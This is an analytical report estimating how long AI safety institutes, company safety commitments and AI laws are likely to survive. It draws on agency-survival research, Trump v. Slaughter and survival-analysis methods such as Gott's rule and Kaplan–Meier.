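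Agencies whose leaders had fixed terms had about a 35% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Party limits more than doubled the chance. But a commission without such protections did worse than an agency with a single head. Lewis's main model estimates effects on the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so they can be added together: −0.69 for a commission, +0.43 for fixed terms and +1.16 for party limits. For a commission with both protections,

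exp(−0.69 + 0.43 + 1.16) = exp(0.90) ≈ 2.5

so it lasts about two and a half times as long as an ordinary agency. A commission with neither lasts half as long, since exp(−0.69) ≈ 0.5. One likely reason is that commissions have a reputation for slowness, which makes them easy targets.

Among the New Deal bodies, the effect of a commission depended on age. The hazard of a body with a commission, relative to one without, at age t was

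exp(3.447 − 1.851 × ln t)

which is about 4 at age three, 1 at about six and a half, and 0.12 at age twenty. The exact values are fragile because only 30 of the bodies had a commission. Independence from any larger agency followed the same pattern, and so, in one of the models, did distance from the president.

New Deal bodies apparently benefited from a powerful patron nearby when they were young, and from being left alone when they were older. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress for 83% of the endings, so most of these bodies ended under the party that had founded them. Some had finished their work on relief for the poor and unemployed. Insulation is meant to protect bodies from opponents, who seldom caused these endings.

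If safety institutes follow the same pattern, the British institute's move into the prime minister's department could protect it for a few years but expose it later, when successors have different priorities. But the New Deal bodies began in an economic emergency under a president who served for twelve years, conditions that few governments share.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* did to fixed terms

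A fixed term protects an official only if the president can't fire her before it ends. For ninety years Congress could restrict such firings at some agencies under a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three.

Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired Slaughter and the other remaining Democrat because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court held that this limit on removal was unconstitutional. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies for penalties. These are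 executive powers, and the Court reasoned that anyone who exercises them must answer to the president.

A seven-year term at such an agency now sets only the latest date a commissioner's term ends. The case did not concern party limits, but those limits do little to constrain a president who can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Lewis measured the benefit of fixed terms while *Humphrey's Executor* was still law, so his estimate probably no longer holds for agencies with executive powers. His results for statutes and budgets are less affected.

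The ruling's reach is unsettled. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of its language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for rules protecting ordinary civil servants from dismissal, although other precedents still make one. On the same day, the Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continued. The majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that don't exercise executive power, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined him in *Slaughter*, wrote that the Federal Reserve ruling was "in serious tension" with that decision.

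The most important exception for AI testing comes from a short passage in *Slaughter*, where the Court noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. It contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. An office that tests models and publishes the results, but can't order companies to do anything, might therefore still be allowed to have leaders whom the president can't fire at will. If Congress also let it block releases or impose fines, it would almost certainly lose that protection. American legislators may have to choose between an independent tester and a powerful one, or create two separate bodies. Even the weaker body's protection is uncertain, because the Court expressly left the limits of executive power for later cases.

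### Independent money and competition for it

An agency that needs a new appropriation each year can lose its funding each year. A separate source of money should remove that danger, and the largest well-supported effect in Lewis's study points this way. Agencies exempt from normal review by the president's budget office had close to a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20% for the rest. (Exemption from the president's power to reorganise agencies had an even larger estimated effect, but only one exempt agency ended, so Lewis advises caution.)

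The 39 agencies exempt from budget review were a mixed group, though, including Amtrak, the Congressional Budget Office and a few regulators that could send their budget requests directly to Congress. Many, including the Office of Technology Assessment, still depended on Congress for money. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues studied whether having its own revenue helped an agency last and found no significant benefit. In Britain, however, agencies that relied less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to close.

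The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lending to households, shows how independent funding can fail to protect an agency from a hostile director or a new law. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 its new acting director told staff to stop most work and declined to request the next payment. That July Congress passed a law that cut the maximum the bureau may draw by nearly half.

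A safety institute could instead charge AI companies for tests. It would then depend on the companies it is supposed to examine, and would lose income whenever they went elsewhere.

Money is also harder to get when many bodies want it. Sociologists who study populations of organisations have long argued that restaurants, for instance, help each other at first by showing that there is demand, and later compete for the same customers. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues applied this idea to independent agencies. If N is the number in existence, their estimate of its effect on the logarithm of the hazard is

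−0.62N + 0.0047N²

which is lowest at N = 0.62 / (2 × 0.0047) ≈ 66. The number of agencies has been at or above that level since 1973. At 75, the highest number in the data, the hazard is nearly half as high again as at 66. Agencies that began in crowded years also remained at higher risk for life, by about 22% for every ten others in existence at the time. Those in the bottom quarter by budget had more than three times the risk of the others.

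Almost all the effect of crowding came after the president who founded an agency had left office. But the model implies that going from 70 to 75 agencies multiplies an agency's hazard of ending by 23, which is hard to believe and suggests that 74 endings were too few to support the model. The general finding that crowding shortens agencies' lives is more plausible than the size of the effect. It concerns agencies that share one government's budget, so it doesn't suggest that the British, Japanese and Canadian institutes endanger one another. Crowding may matter more within Washington, where the American office has a small budget and other parts of the government have also begun to review models.

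### Allies, monitors and penalties

People who benefit from an institution or a rule can defend it when politicians lose interest, as airlines did with deregulation and patients did with health insurance. Lewis thought such support was the main rival explanation for his results, but he had no direct measure of it, so he used an agency's type of work as a proxy. Regulatory agencies had about a 48% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25% for non-regulatory ones.

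To protect an institution or rule, its supporters have to be able to influence the people who decide whether it continues. USAID had American allies, including contractors, charities and farmers who sold it food, but most of the people who depended on its programmes lived abroad and had no vote. AI safety has a similar difficulty because its benefits are spread across everyone and consist largely of accidents that don't happen. Laws that require outside audits may gain more organised support, since they give auditing firms a reason to defend them. These firms would want audits to continue but would have less reason to want them to be strict.

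Outside monitoring should help by revealing a loss of function while there is still time to object. None of the three agency studies measured its effect. In Carpenter and Lewis's theory, monitoring could even shorten an agency's life, because politicians close agencies when they learn of trouble. It is better understood as protecting an agency's work than its survival. Monitors also need protection. On 10 February 2025, USAID's inspector general reported that the aid freeze had put $489 million of food at risk of spoiling, and the White House fired him the next day.

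Legal penalties give companies a reason to comply that voluntary promises lack, but also a reason to oppose the rule. New York cut the fines in its AI law before signing it, Korea postponed the fines in its own, and Congress ended the Affordable Care Act's penalty for going without health insurance but kept the legal requirement to have it. No study has measured whether laws with penalties last longer than similar laws without them. Penalties probably make a rule more likely to be effective if it survives, but make its survival less certain.

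### Whether the design or the politics does the protecting

Founders don't hand out these protections at random, so a correlation between design and survival may mislead. Suppose half of all agencies have strong political support and a hazard of 2% a year, while the other half have weak support and a hazard of 6%. A founding statute makes no difference to either. But strong supporters are better at getting laws passed, so 75% of the well-supported agencies have a statute and only 25% of the others do. The average hazards at the start are then

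with a statute: 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% = 3%

without one: 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 6% = 5%

A researcher who couldn't see the support would conclude that a statute cuts the risk by 40%, which is close to Lewis's 46%.

The bias can also run the other way, because founders may insulate the bodies they expect opponents to attack. If statutes halve the risk, but 75% of the weakly supported agencies have one and only 25% of the strongly supported ones do, the average risk would be 2.5% with a statute and 3% without. A 50% reduction would therefore look like one of about 17%.

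Lewis tried to address this problem by controlling for divided government when an agency was created and, in other versions, for the political distance between the president and the House, the size of the majority and the year of creation. His conclusions held, but these controls capture the general politics of the time, not how much support a particular agency had. The New Deal study deals with the problem better in one respect, because all 63 bodies began under the same president, with his party in control of Congress. It found that a statute made no clear difference, which is a reason to treat Lewis's figure as a rough upper estimate.

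### Proposals for the American and British institutes

The House bill to give the American office a basis in statute would authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress allowed it for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment in committee to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the office needed. He did the same with an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money. The committee approved the bill, but it had not become law by early December and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

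The bill would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to replace the office's tasks by press release, as happened in 2025. It would not guarantee funding, and neither did the Office of Technology Assessment's act. It also would not keep the office's staff in their jobs or make the office publish. A clause requiring the office to publish its evaluations by set dates would address its present weakness more directly, because Congress and the press could see at once when it missed a deadline.

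In Britain, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called in November 2026 for a statutory AI regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. Their report lists ten gaps in the law, including no power to stop a dangerous system, no duty to report incidents, and too little protection for whistleblowers. The government has not committed itself. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

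ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants to make the AI institute the regulator, with the power to license developers of advanced models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that the AI institute be independent of ministers but not a regulator.

The evidence on survival slightly favours a body with regulatory powers, because regulators lasted relatively long in both the American and the British data. But companies that now let the institute test their models may share less with a body that can fine them. Creating a separate regulator would avoid this problem, but the institute would then lack a regulator's protections unless the same law established both.

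A statute also protects an institution less in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually repeal it. In 2011 Parliament gave ministers the power to abolish a list of statutory bodies by order. To survive, a British regulator would rely more on the companies, investors and voters who had come to depend on it.

### The case against durability

Protecting a rule from change preserves its flaws as well as its merits. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and the ban came to cover pesticide residues that regulators considered harmless. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

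Rules about AI can become outdated much faster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model needs the strictest duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After five years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with

10²⁵ / 2⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³ calculations

and escape the presumption, although the model would be just as dangerous. Rules that nobody can update would then miss the models they were meant for.

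Insulating agencies from political control also raises a democratic objection, because voters who elect a president to change policy may find that much of the government doesn't answer to him. In the 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways, because "transportation should be no political football". As president he found transport policy split among agencies he couldn't coordinate, and he came to support a single department. Lewis uses the story to show that decisions to insulate agencies can each be reasonable but together make government hard to manage. Boin and his co-authors add that an agency that faces no risk of closure has less reason to serve the public well.

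These are strong arguments against making everything permanent, but they apply more to some parts of a law than to others. A legislature can fix the aim and let officials adjust the numbers. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires air standards that protect public health and requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years. The AI Act similarly lets the European Commission change the computing threshold without reopening the whole law. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers.

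Scheduled review works only if someone can enforce the schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency set its limit for lead in the air in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, after campaigners had sued over missed reviews. The aim of limiting lead survived those thirty years, but the limit itself fell far behind the science, and the 2008 revision made it ten times stricter.

Officials who can adjust a threshold can also loosen it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI research. A legislature could let the regulator tighten a threshold on its own but require a vote, or at least published evidence and a waiting period, to loosen it. That would make it harder to loosen a threshold unnoticed, but it would also preserve any threshold that was too strict from the start, as happened with the rule on additives. Sunset clauses instead force a decision on the whole law, which puts it at risk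 at a time when public attention may have faded.

Boin and his co-authors conclude that founders should "design for adaptation", because features that protect an agency when it is young may endanger it later. The advice is sensible, but their study did not measure adaptation. The later study of 142 agencies did, by recording changes to each agency's stated mission, and it found that the link between adaptation and survival depended on timing. Agencies that changed their mission in the two years before a relevant new law had about four times the hazard of ending that other agencies had, while those that changed it in the two years afterwards had about a tenth of the others' hazard.

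The result is limited evidence that an agency should wait for legislators to decide before it reinvents itself. Such changes were rare, at little more than 1% of the years in the data. An agency also has to survive a new law before it can respond to it, which probably accounts for some of the advantage of changing late, although Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues doubt that this explains their result.

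## A worked estimate of how long today's AI bodies, promises and laws will last

A three-year-old safety institute has an estimated 23% to 97% chance of lasting ten more years, depending on the method. The low figure is based only on the institute's age, and the high one assumes that it will survive at the same rate as American agencies that were already established in 1923. Both are poor guides to how long a new AI body will last.

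### Starting from older agencies

Kaufman found that 148 of 175 agencies still existed after fifty years. If their hazard was constant,

exp(−50h) = 148/175, so h = −ln(0.846) / 50 ≈ 0.34% a year

At that rate, 97% of agencies would last ten years. That figure is too high for a new body, because Kaufman's agencies had already survived their early years.

The hazards that include young agencies are much higher, at 3.9% a year in Lewis's American data and 7.4% in Greasley and Hanretty's British data.

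Lewis's average also mixes agencies that have a founding statute with agencies that don't, and the American and British institutes have none. In his main model a statute multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.73), or 0.48. In the version of his data that Carpenter and Lewis used, statutory agencies account for 49% of the agency-years. If x is the hazard without a statute, then

0.51x + (0.49 × 0.48x) = 3.9%, so x ≈ 5.2% a year

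This assumes that the two groups of agencies faced otherwise similar conditions.

| Base rate | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman's established agencies | 0.34% | 97% |
| Lewis, all agencies | 3.9% | 68% |
| Lewis, agencies without a founding statute | 5.2% | 59% |
| Greasley and Hanretty, British bodies | 7.4% | 48% |

These estimates assume a constant hazard, but Carpenter and Lewis found that risk peaks early, so the true figures for a three-year-old body may be somewhat lower.

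### Using age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last without any data on similar things. According to the rule in Gott (1993), *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, if a thing is a years old,

P(lasting another t years) = a / (a + t)

A three-year-old institute therefore has a 50% chance (3/6) of lasting three more years and a 23% chance (3/13) of lasting ten more. With 95% confidence, its remaining life is between four weeks (1/39 of its age) and 117 years (39 times its age).

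Gott assumes that the moment when someone observes the thing is not special, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime. The chance that the observation falls in the first 3/13 of that lifetime is 3/13. If it does, and the thing is three years old, its lifetime is at least thirteen years, so it will last at least ten more.

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests of the 95% range. Of 44 New York plays and musicals running on one day in 1993, 40 had since closed, all within the range. The range was also right for 295 of 312 world leaders, or 94.6%.

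The main objection is that the argument works only for someone who doesn't know the thing's age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that once the age is known, the prediction depends on how long things of that kind usually last. If S(T) is the share that reach age T, then

P(lasting another t years) = S(a + t) / S(a)

This matches Gott's rule only if S(T) is proportional to 1/T, which means that things of this kind have no typical lifespan. Dogs do have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves picked the six dogs that were over ten years old from a list of 24 belonging to colleagues. Gott's rule gave each of the six a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would die before then. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. Gott replied that the rule applies to a random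 dog, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. Caves answered that a rule limited in this way can't predict anything about a particular dog.

The rule assumes that there is no typical lifespan, so it treats every constant hazard as equally likely at the start, with 400% a year as plausible as 4%. This makes it very pessimistic about young things. For a three-year-old institute, it implies a current hazard of 1/3, or 33% a year, which is more than four times the British rate.

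Government bodies also have obvious time scales, such as elections and yearly budgets. Gott would not apply the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. People who study AI institutes because the institutes are new are in much the same position.

Gott accepts that data on similar cases can give a more accurate answer. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Including the constitutional two-term limit and the chances of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served another 2,795 days.

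Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the weaker claim that in many circumstances an older process is likely to have a longer future. That claim is reasonable for agencies, but it gives no number. Gott's 23% is best treated as a pessimistic benchmark for someone who knows nothing about government bodies.

### Counting the AI cases

The AI record is short, so the result depends heavily on which cases enter the count. The rule here is that a case must have begun in 2023 or later and belong to one of three groups:

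- **Institutes:** new national bodies for testing advanced models that opened by the end of 2024. This leaves out Singapore, which gave the job to an existing centre, and the EU's AI Office, which is mainly a regulator.
- **Commitments:** the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and major dated pledges that these companies made to governments or the public. A whole policy counts once, and its clauses do not count separately.
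- **Laws:** broad American, European or Korean measures that put duties on companies because of AI's risks. The clock starts when the legislature passes the law or the president signs the order. For the EU's AI Act it starts at signature.

Under the strict definition, a case ends when someone formally abolishes it, whether or not a successor follows. Under the broad definition, it also ends if it loses a central duty, its main work or enforcement stops or is delayed by a year or more, or it gains an aim its founders did not give it. The broad figure measures the time to the first serious weakening, even if the body or law later recovers.

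In the table, lifetimes are in months, and a plus sign means that the case was still going in December 2026.

| Case | Began | Strict | Broad | Ending or first serious weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Nov 2023 | 37+ | 37+ | Still in force |
| American institute | Nov 2023 | 37+ | 19 | Change of purpose, June 2025 |
| Japanese institute | Feb 2024 | 34+ | 34+ | Still in force |
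| Canadian institute | Nov 2024 | 25+ | 25+ | Still in force |
| Korean institute | Nov 2024 | 25+ | 25+ | Still in force |
| White House pledges | July 2023 | 41+ | 41+ | Still in force |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | July 2023 | 10 | 10 | Abolition, with its team, May 2024 |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Sept 2023 | 39+ | 29 | Loss of function: general promise to pause dropped, Feb 2026 |
| Bletchley promise on testing | Nov 2023 | 37+ | 37+ | Still in force |
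| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dec 2023 | 36+ | 36+ | Still in force |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 31+ | 31+ | Still in force |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | May 2024 | 31+ | 31+ | Still in force |
| Access agreements with the American institute | Aug 2024 | 28+ | 28+ | Still in force |
| White House accord | Sept 2026 | 3+ | 3+ | Still in force |
| Biden's executive order | Oct 2023 | 15 | 15 | Abolition, Jan 2025 |
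| Colorado's 2024 act | May 2024 | 24 | 24 | Replacement, May 2026 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 30+ | 25 | Loss of function: high-risk duties postponed, July 2026 |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Dec 2024 | 24+ | 13 | Loss of function: no fines for at least a year, from Jan 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | June 2025 | 18+ | 6 | Loss of function: ban on dangerous releases removed, Dec 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Sept 2025 | 15+ | 15+ | Still in force |
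| Colorado's 2026 act | May 2026 | 7+ | 7+ | Still in force |
| Illinois's AI safety law | July 2026 | 5+ | 5+ | Still in force |

#### The Kaplan–Meier method

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to handle censored cases in 1958. At each age at which something ends, a researcher counts how many cases have reached that age (n) and how many end then (d). The share that survive that age is 1 − d/n, and multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve:

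S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all endings up to age t

A case that is still going counts in n until it reaches its present age and then drops out.

Under the strict definition, two of the eight laws have ended. Biden's order ended at 15 months. Six of the laws have reached that age, and 5/6 of them survived past it. Colorado's first act ended at 24 months. Three laws have reached that age, and 2/3 of them survived past it.

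S(24 months) = 5/6 × 2/3 ≈ 56%

D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021) warn in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* that the method needs exact dates, which make a large difference here. California's law and Korea's count as having reached 15 and 24 months only because the table uses whole months. Counted in days, both fall slightly short of those ages, and the result becomes 4/5 × 1/2 = 40%.

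D'Arrigo and colleagues also give Greenwood's formula for the variance of the estimate:

Var(S) = S² × sum of d / (n(n − d))

The variance of the 56% figure is 0.31 × (1/30 + 1/6) ≈ 0.062, and the standard error is its square root, about 25 percentage points. The usual 95% range would run from 7% to just over 100%.

The same calculation for each group gives these shares surviving to 30 months:

| Group | Strict | Broad |
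|---|---|---|
| Institutes | 100% | 80% |
| Commitments | 88% | 73% |
| Laws | 56% | 0% |

The zero for laws comes from a single case, the EU's AI Act. It is the only law in the table that passed 24 months without ending or being seriously weakened, and the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties at 25 months. At 24 months the broad figure was still 26%.

The other broad figures also each depend on a single judgement. If Britain's renaming of its institute in February 2025 counts as a change of purpose, the figure for institutes falls from 80% to 60%. If OpenAI's April 2025 revision counts as a serious weakening, the figure for commitments falls from 73% to 60%.

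The method also overstates the chance of one kind of setback when another can happen first, as *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains. For these laws, it gives a 63% chance of repeal as the first setback within 25 months and a 100% chance of weakening, which add up to an impossible 163%. The alternative described in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* counts a repeal only if no weakening came before it. That gives 43% for repeal and 57% for weakening.

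### Ranges for the next ten years

Every AI case here is less than four years old, so a forecast to December 2036 requires an assumption about the hazard beyond that age. The ranges below assume it stays constant. They combine the rates in the AI record with the closest older base rates and are rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Kind | Still formally in existence | No serious weakening |
|---|---|---|
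| Safety institute | 50–70% | 15–40% |
| Company commitment | 50–65% | 20–40% |
| AI statute | 40–90% | under 5% to 65% |

The five institutes have existed for a combined 13.2 years and none has been abolished, which would give a hazard of zero. Treating those years as a single age in Gott's formula gives a 13.2 / 23.2, or 57%, chance of lasting another ten years, which lies between the British and American base rates. One case of serious weakening in 11.7 years is a hazard of 8.6% a year, and at that rate 42% of institutes would escape it for ten years. If the British renaming also counts, there are two cases in 9.8 years, and only 13% would escape.

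The commitments had one formal ending in 21.3 years, which gives a 63% chance of lasting ten years. No older study measures how long company promises last. The lower figure of 50% is the chance that a typical listed company survives, and a promise could easily end before the company does. So the range for commitments is probably too narrow and too optimistic, especially for a promise that would delay a profitable product.

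For statutes, the low figures come from the AI record and the high ones from American federal programs. AI statutes have had one formal ending in 10.3 years and four serious weakenings in 7.9 years. At that rate of weakening, fewer than 1% of statutes would go ten years without being seriously weakened. That figure is almost certainly too pessimistic, because most of those years came before the laws' main duties applied. But federal programs are a generous comparison, because few of them face opponents as determined as the technology companies.

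The ranges for statutes don't apply to executive orders. About 75% of orders would survive ten years at the average rate, but that average is a poor guide to orders the parties disagree about, such as Biden's.

#### Where these figures could be wrong

One more ending would substantially change most of these estimates. The five institutes have existed for a combined 13.2 years with no abolitions. That record is compatible with any constant abolition rate up to about 23% a year, because even at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none.

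Failures also attract more attention than survivals. OpenAI's computing pledge is famous partly because the company didn't keep it, while many narrower state AI laws are missing from the table because little has happened to them. Adding ten such laws, each two years old and still in force, would cut the estimated yearly hazard for statutes from 9.8% to 3.3% and raise the chance of lasting ten years from 38% to 72%.

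The calculation also ignores that several endings share a cause. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 led to both the end of Biden's order and the American institute's new aims, so those two endings are closer to one observation than two. The United States will inaugurate a president in January 2029 and again in January 2033. Suppose each inauguration has a 50% chance of changing the president's party, and a change of party has a 60% chance of ending a given policy. The policy then has a (1 − 0.3)² = 49% chance of surviving both inaugurations. But if one party founded five such policies, most of them would probably survive or end together.

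### How long each would need to last

A law has to last at least until it applies. The EU's high-risk duties are now due to start in December 2027, 42 months after the Act's signature. AI laws waiting to apply have been weakened about 0.52 times a year. At that rate, the duties have an exp(−0.52) = 59% chance of reaching their new start date without being weakened again. After that, they must stay in force long enough for authorities to investigate companies and for courts to settle the first disputes.

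A promise to pause works only if it is still in force when the danger it describes arrives. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause after 29 months, about nine months before it declared that its threshold for AI-driven research had been met.

An institute's job has no natural end while companies keep releasing more capable models, unless another body takes over the testing. For an 80% chance of lasting T years, its hazard can be at most

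h = −ln(0.8) / T

This is 2.2% a year over ten years and 1.1% a year over twenty. The rate calculated from Lewis's data for agencies with a founding statute is about 2.5% a year, which is close to the ten-year rate but more than twice the twenty-year rate.
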